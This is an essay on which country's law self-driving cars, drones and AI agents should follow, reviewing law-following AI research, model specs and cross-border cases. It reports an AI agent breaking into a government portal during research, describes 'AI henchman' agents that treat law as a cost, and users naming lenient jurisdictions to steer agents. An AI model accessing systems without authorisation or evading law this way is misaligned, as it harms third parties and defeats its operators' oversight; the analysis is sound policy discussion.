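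An engineer can test a planned manoeuvre against a formula and see exactly which condition fails. But formulas are slow to write, and S, F and C each need their own definition. "Cutting in", for example, could start when a car's wheel touches the lane marking or when the driver begins to steer.

### Language models that read the driver's handbook

Language models could make much of this work unnecessary by reading the rules in prose. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaDA, a system for adapting a driving plan to a new place. LLaDA starts with a description of the situation and the plan that a driver or an ordinary planning program would follow. A language model searches the local driver's handbook for relevant passages and then revises the plan. For example, a car trained in California might plan to turn right at a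 red light after stopping, which New York City forbids unless a sign permits it.

Participants in a user study found LLaDA's instructions useful in unexpected situations. On recordings of real driving, LLaDA outperformed the other planners on every measure used. This result is promising but is only weak evidence of safety on the road, because the other cars in a recording cannot react to a changed plan. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so misreading a handbook is probably a smaller problem now than responding quickly and consistently in traffic.

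A handbook is also not the law, because it simplifies the statute and mixes legal duties with advice. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai et al., 2024) addresses this by having a language model retrieve passages from traffic regulations and separate mandatory rules from safety guidance before judging a manoeuvre.

*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) instead uses a language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic for people to review. For cars and drones, the best arrangement seems to be for the model to do the slow work of drafting, a lawyer and an engineer to check each formula, and the vehicle to run only what they have approved. An AI agent that visits a new website every few seconds cannot wait for such a review and will have to rely more on the model's own reading of the rules.

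### Standards such as "reasonable care"

Many rules have no number to put into a formula. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel "safely and legally", judged by the location and circumstances of its intended use. A contract may require "best efforts" or "reasonableness". *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) argues that such terms need interpretation, which fixed code cannot provide but AI might. Fisher and McCormack run the two organisations behind the Legal Context Protocol, so they have an interest in agents making contracts, but their point about fixed code is sound.

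A language model can give a plausible opinion on whether driving past a school at 40 km/h in fog was reasonable. That opinion is a prediction of what a court would decide, and courts in two countries could decide differently on the same facts. The car is bound by the legal standard as the courts of the selected country interpret it. Designers can reduce the risk of breaching that standard by choosing cautious thresholds, but a car that meets all of them could still be driving carelessly for the conditions.

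### A road that closes at noon

Suppose a council lawfully closes a street at noon because of a burst water main, and a self-driving car last updated its data at 11. The closure binds the car's operator from noon, so the car should obey a barrier or a temporary sign even if its data shows an open road.

English law gives drivers some protection from rules they could not have known about. A court generally cannot convict someone of exceeding a speed limit set by an order unless signs showed that limit. Drivers have no equivalent protection when the digital record of a limit is missing. If cars come to depend on digital records more than on signs, Parliament will have to consider adding that protection.

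A contract, by contrast, normally binds both sides to the terms the agent accepted, even if the seller changes them an hour later. The Legal Context Protocol says that agents should keep a copy of the seller's small file for no more than 24 hours. The terms can change within that time, so the agent needs to compare the fingerprints again just before paying.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, which would keep the law up to date as well as the contract. It would tie every AI agent to a responsible person or company and to a legal document that software checks as the agent acts. A "legal context clause" in that document would bring in the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act. Most public law should be applied as it stands at that time, but the system would need governments to publish their laws quickly and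 in usable form, which English councils do not yet have to do for speed limits. The paper's open questions include the system's basis in legislation and its testing in practice.

### When the file and the law disagree

Suppose a council's order limits a street to 20 mph until 9:15 on school days, but someone types 9:00 into the digital version. A car that passes at 9:10 doing 30 mph has broken the law, because only the order is legally binding. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes a digital order as "not a legal document" but an extract from one.

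A fine would be unfair to an operator whose car followed the government's own incorrect data. Parliament could give the operator a defence without affecting the claim of a child the car had injured. The argument for a defence is weaker when a file is missing, because the operator then at least knows to look elsewhere.

A legislature could instead make the file binding, as Czechia has done with its drone zones. This works well for boundaries, because coordinates are more exact than a description in words. For rules that need interpretation, it would give the force of law to a programmer's choices, written in code that few citizens could read. As a compromise, the legislature could make the file and the prose equally authoritative, like the English and French versions of Canada's federal statutes. Canadian courts look for the meaning that the two versions share. A judge would still have to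 choose between 9:00 and 9:15, so this approach suits ambiguities better than typing errors. Without such legislation, the statute or the order prevails over the file.

### Two files for the same place

Two English authorities may both have orders that affect the same street. The Department for Transport's *A Tour of the Data Model* says that each digital order identifies the authority that created it and every authority whose roads it affects. Software can therefore detect the overlap, but English law determines which order prevails.

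There may be no higher law of this kind between countries. Germany, Austria and Switzerland have never agreed where their borders run through the main part of Lake Constance. If all three published files of drone zones for the middle of the lake, the zones could overlap, and each country's courts would treat that country's law as binding. A software company that loaded only the Swiss file would in effect be taking Switzerland's side, probably without meaning to.

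Where the files are compatible, a drone can follow all of them by applying the lowest height limit and every ban. If one country requires something that another prohibits, the operator should stay out until the authorities agree on a rule. The three countries have already done this for boats on the lake, adopting common navigation rules in the 1970s without settling the border. A ferry captain therefore doesn't need to know which country the ferry is in to know how to pass another vessel.

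## Who should choose the law a machine obeys

When an autonomous system crosses a border, the choice of which country's law it follows could be made by a state, the developer, the operator or user, or the system itself. Kolt and colleagues study how to design AI systems that comply with the law, an approach they call legal alignment. They list legislators, courts, developers and users as possible decision-makers and leave the question open.

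States still largely choose which law physical machines obey, because a drone, ship or driverless car often needs a government's approval before it sets off. An AI agent usually needs no approval to open a foreign website, so its developer and operator choose by default, and a state may learn of their choice only when something goes wrong.

### What each chooser can decide

A state has the best claim to choose the law a machine obeys. In a democracy, people can vote lawmakers out and challenge a law in court, which is why Kolt and colleagues prefer law to a company's private policies. California and New York have passed AI laws that refer to models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. Those acts are crimes almost everywhere, so it hardly matters which country's law is used to judge them. But a state can decide only how far its own law reaches.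 When France forbids a sale that the United States permits, neither legislature can decide for the other which law applies.

By training a rule into a model once, a developer can change how the model behaves for every user. Developers can therefore enforce law effectively, but they would have too much power if they also chose which law to enforce. A few companies would decide which foreign laws their models would help hundreds of millions of people break. Kolt and colleagues complain that outsiders often cannot see how companies make such decisions.

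The operator is the natural choice to work out which countries a task will involve, because it knows the task and bears most of the legal duties. But it also gains the most from choosing lenient rules. The system has the newest information, such as the discovery that the cheapest seller is in Australia, but it has no democratic mandate and courts cannot fine it.

Dividing the choice of law among states, operators and developers makes more sense than leaving it all to one of them. Each state decides when its own law applies. The operator lists the countries a task may involve, and the developer sets a minimum standard that no operator can lower. The system checks the list as it works and stops when it reaches a country that is not on it.

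### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should not be free to leave the law out. Their case has five premises:

1. AI agents may soon be able to do anything on a computer that a human expert can, including fraud, hacking and extortion.
2. Loyalty does not make an agent law-abiding. A loyal agent may treat the law as one more cost and break it when the gain is worth the risk, like a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit only to avoid a search. They call such an agent an "AI henchman" and expect some customers to want one.
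3. Punishing people afterwards deters too little. An AI henchman would not betray its employer for a lighter sentence, and its owner could erase its memory. Legal immunity often protects governments and their officials from lawsuits.
4. Language models can reason about laws written in ordinary prose, so engineers no longer have to translate each law into code first.
5. The law already expects human agents to refuse. Employees owe obedience only to lawful instructions and remain liable for illegal acts that their employer ordered.

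They conclude that the law should require AI agents to be designed to refuse illegal instructions, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They do not demand perfect obedience to every statute, and would give priority to core criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law of compensation for wrongs.

The second premise looks stronger now than when it was published in 2025. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal while researching medical spending, so an agent can break the law even when its user has asked for nothing illegal. The third premise is convincing for governments but less so for companies, whose assets a court can seize. A company that expected to pay for its agent's crimes would have good reason to build one that obeys the law.

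None of the article's premises determines which country's law an agent should obey. The article illustrates the danger with an agent that extorts a teenage cryptocurrency investor and with military agents that kill a president's election rival, and it assumes in a footnote that everything relevant happens within US jurisdiction. If the teenager lived in Toronto, little would change, because extortion is also a crime in Canada. The choice of country matters more in constitutional law, since the American guarantee of free speech protects material that other democracies ban.

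O'Keefe and colleagues list "which laws" an agent should follow as a question for further research. In discussing it, they compare laws by importance, noting that refraining from murder matters more than refraining from jaywalking. They also appeal to the legitimacy of laws that a democratic society has made for itself. The appeal to legitimacy is weaker for a foreign law, even a democratic one, because the user had no vote on it.

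The question of which country's law applies also arises when an agent has to interpret an unclear law. One option is for the agent to predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. American federal courts make a similar prediction when they have to guess how a state's highest court would decide a point of that state's law. But the federal judge already knows which state's law to apply. An agent selling medals from Lyon to Texas would first have to decide whether to predict the ruling of a French court or an American one.

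### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI told models to comply with applicable laws. In the note *Introducing the Model Spec*, it acknowledged that legality can depend on context, "such as the jurisdictions in which the developer and user are located", where "developer" means a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models. The note leaves out the people an action affects, who matter much more once a model can send messages and spend money.

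Under the February 2025 version, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, models "must not engage in illegal activity", including producing illegal content and directly taking illegal actions. The rule still referred to "applicable laws", a phrase that does not identify a country.

The Model Spec is clearer about who may give orders. Under the October 2025 version, a model obeys users and developers unless the request falls into a category that requires refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model that follows this approach has little room to decide that a foreign law is unjust. Another aim of the document is to maintain OpenAI's "license to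 operate", which gives the company a reason to respect the laws, even bad ones, of any country where it wants customers.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* emphasises good judgement in situations that instructions do not explicitly address, while models remain faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the duty to obey applicable laws has probably survived in some form.

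Anthropic gives its model Claude a document called a constitution. In the 2023 version, which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, Anthropic asked Claude to prefer answers with the least connection to illegal activity. According to Kolt and colleagues, the January 2026 version no longer incorporates such texts. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh many values, in no particular order, including the rule of law and legitimate authority but also political and religious freedom. Those values conflict when a foreign government bans criticism of itself, so Anthropic's approach leaves more to the model's judgement than a chain of command does.

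*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish model specs with little independent guidance on how to write them. These specs could usefully include a clause on foreign law, explaining which connections to a country make its law count, what the model does when two countries' laws conflict, and who may change these rules.

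### Looking up the right country's law

Kolt and colleagues propose two technical methods. A company could maintain an up-to-date legal database for each country and let the agent consult it while working. It could also put rules about jurisdiction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. A French travel agency, for example, could instruct its agent to follow French consumer law for every customer who lives in France.

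An operator can rewrite a system prompt cheaply on the day a law changes, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive. But the operator has to foresee which countries will be involved, and an agent that visits 400 shops in search of a coffee machine will come across some that nobody foresaw. A database with a section for each country helps with these, provided the agent knows which section to open. The two methods work best together, with the prompt covering the countries of the user and operator and the database covering any others the agent encounters.

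Neither method is safe without testing, and Kolt and colleagues say it is critical to evaluate how accurately systems determine jurisdiction. Several of the tests they cite cover a single body of law, such as the GDPR or the EU AI Act. A model taking one of these tests doesn't have to work out which law applies, so a high score is weak evidence that it could handle a task in three countries.

A better test would change one fact at a time. For the claim against the taxi operator in Badajoz, the model's answer should change from Spanish to Portuguese law if the pedestrian lives in Portugal instead of Ireland. If the pedestrian still lives in Ireland but has a Portuguese passport, the answer should remain Spanish law. A model that had only learned to associate Portuguese people with Portuguese law would get the passport case wrong.

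The test should also penalise incomplete answers, such as one that names the contract law for the medal sale but leaves out French criminal law. Testers should run each case many times, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Otherwise, an average score could hide the fact that a model sends one customer's parcel and refuses an identical one. Kolt and colleagues suggest also varying the setting that controls how random the answers are.

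### An article mocking a king

Suppose a user in Chicago asks an agent to email a satirical article about the Thai king to a reader in Bangkok. American law protects the article. Under Thai law, insulting the king carries three to fifteen years in prison, even if the insult was made abroad. In 2011 a Thai court sentenced an American citizen to two and a half years in prison for posting translations from a banned royal biography while he lived in Colorado. Police had arrested him while he was visiting Thailand.

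Leaving the choice to states does not produce a single answer. Thailand has a real connection to the email through its reader, who is in Bangkok, and the United States has one through the sender. The user can obey both countries' laws by not sending it, but always following the strictest rule would let Thai law decide what an American may write to anyone in Thailand.

If the developer chose, it would probably refuse. Refusing annoys one customer, while sending could get the company shut out of the Thai market or put its staff there at risk. That is an understandable business decision, but the company would be making it for every user in the world.

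If the user alone chose the law, the reader, who is in the most danger, would have no say. The user would choose American law and, with no plans to visit Thailand, would risk almost nothing. But in 2016 Thai police charged a woman over a one-word reply to a private message about the monarchy, and a court took more than four years to acquit her.

The agent should not refuse merely because Thai law bans the article. It should tell the user about the ban and the risk of arrest on a later trip, and ask whether the reader wants the article. If the reader is a journalist who requested it, the agent can send it by whatever channel the reader considers safe. If the reader doesn't know it is coming, the agent should not send it. An operator with employees in Bangkok could reasonably set a stricter rule.

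This answer treats the Thai statute as evidence of danger to people, not as a command that binds everyone. The agent would still be helping the user break a foreign criminal law. It should do that only under a policy its developer has published in advance, because no one could hold a model to account if it made up such exceptions as it went along.

### Unjust laws

Kolt and colleagues think a well-aligned system would clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority with no power to change it. If systems chose which laws to follow, they could undermine the equal application of the law and, over time, the rule of law.

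One suggested response is to align systems with international human rights, even where domestic law violates them. In the case of the Thai king, the relevant treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which both Thailand and the United States have joined. It protects the freedom to send and receive information "regardless of frontiers". In 2011 the UN committee that monitors the treaty expressed concern about laws against insulting monarchs. But the treaty permits limits that protect reputation, national security and public order, so Thailand can argue that its law is allowed.

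The main advantage of this approach is that no AI company wrote the standard. A developer could publish a short list of the kinds of foreign law its agents will not enforce, citing the treaty article that justifies each refusal. Thailand might respond by blocking the service, and the developer would have to accept that.

A Chinese developer could also publish a list and put American sanctions on it. Outsiders could compare the two lists with the treaties, but the treaties provide less common ground than they seem to, because China signed the covenant in 1998 and has never ratified it. The policy would work better for extreme cases than for ordinary political disputes between large countries.

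### Shopping for a lenient law

If an instruction can determine which country's law an agent follows, a dishonest user can name whichever country suits them. Someone in Leeds who wants help with an illegal gambling site could tell the agent that the business is based in a country where such sites are legal. A company could do the same on a larger scale by setting up a foreign subsidiary and naming its country in the system prompt.

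The best protection is to let instructions freely add countries whose laws the agent must follow, but not remove them. The person in Leeds could tell the agent to follow Maltese law as well as English law, but not instead of it. To drop a country, the operator would need evidence that the task no longer involves it, such as a verified change of address. The only other exceptions would be those the developer has published for unjust laws. This would occasionally inconvenience honest users, who would have to prove where they live, as they do when opening a bank account.

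None of this stops a user from switching to a model that doesn't follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a government's AI agents could refuse to deal with other agents that can't prove they follow the law. They also describe chips that would run only certified agents. Either measure would shrink the market for AI henchmen. But the certifying country would then choose the law for everyone who bought the chips, and a country that disliked the choice would have another reason to build its own chips.

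### Laws that officials seldom enforce

Lawmakers wrote many rules on the assumption that people would sometimes break them. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that obeys every traffic law and so cannot speed in a medical emergency. Strict obedience causes more problems across a border. Local people know which old laws the police ignore, but an agent that reads a foreign statute may not learn that it has gone unenforced for decades, and could obey a law that the country's own citizens have forgotten.

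Breaking a law can also lead to its repeal. Until 2018 Germany had a special offence of insulting foreign heads of state. In 2016 a comedian read a crude poem about the Turkish president on television, and Turkey demanded a prosecution. Prosecutors dropped the case, and parliament abolished the offence. If the broadcaster's software had refused to transmit the poem, the law might still be in force. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve, and are open to letting agents take some legal risk.

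But it would be a mistake to let agents ignore any law that seems unlikely to lead to punishment, because that is how an AI henchman reasons. An agent should look for a better reason to set a law aside, such as official guidance or a legal defence for emergencies. If it finds none, and the rule is merely minor and apparently forgotten, it can tell the user and let them decide whether to do that step themselves. A person then takes responsibility, as the comedian did.

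### Mistakes that every copy repeats

O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time. Language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Today's models are far better, and an agent can look up a rule. But recall, the weaker skill in 2023, matters most abroad, where an agent has to realise that an unfamiliar rule exists before it can search for it.

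Better models will still reach different conclusions from courts when the law is unsettled. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. A widely used model could do so in a million cases before a court heard the first, while a lawyer with the same theory would affect only a few clients.

They also fear the reverse, that one American trial judge could change how every law-following agent behaves by reinterpreting a statute. They propose sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. No such panel exists internationally. If a developer built a Paris court's ruling into its model without recording that it was French, agents in Peru would start to follow it. Each ruling in a legal database therefore needs a label showing which country and kind of case it covers.

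### Asking a person in doubtful cases

An agent could act alone when the law is clear and ask a human when it is not. O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following agents to consult lawyers sometimes, but think that asking about every legal question would make them far less efficient. Kolt and colleagues note that the law sometimes requires human agents, too, to ask the person they work for what to do.

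A cross-border case is clear if every country with a genuine connection to the task permits the act, or if they all forbid it. It is unclear if those countries disagree, if the agent cannot tell which countries are involved, or if a rule has two plausible readings. How much the doubt matters depends on the stakes. An agent can reasonably guess at the labelling rules for a €15 kettle that the buyer can return, but not at the export rules for a drone engine.

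The number of referrals could still become large. Suppose a service handles a million cross-border tasks a day and refers 1% of them to lawyers. If each of those 10,000 questions takes ten minutes, the service needs about 208 lawyers working eight hours a day. But many questions would repeat. One lawyer could decide whether an Oregon shop may send a certain vitamin pill to France, and the agents could reuse the answer until the law changed.

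Confident mistakes are a bigger weakness. If the service is wrong about 0.1% of the tasks it does not refer, it makes 990 errors a day that no human sees. The operator should therefore have lawyers check a random sample of the cases that the agents classified as clear. Otherwise it would learn about those errors only from customers, regulators or the police.

The agent also needs to ask the right person. The user in Chicago knows whether the reader wanted the article but probably knows nothing about Thai criminal law. A lawyer can explain the law but should not have to decide whether the company will defy a government. That decision belongs to a named executive, who can answer for it. If the agent sent every question to the user as a box to tick, most users would tick it without reading, and the company would have shifted the blame to them without reducing the risk.

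The operator must also decide what the agent does if nobody replies. For an email or a purchase, it can wait, since a delay does little harm. But waiting should not be the rule for everything, because a crewless ship that has found people in the water cannot leave them there until a lawyer replies.
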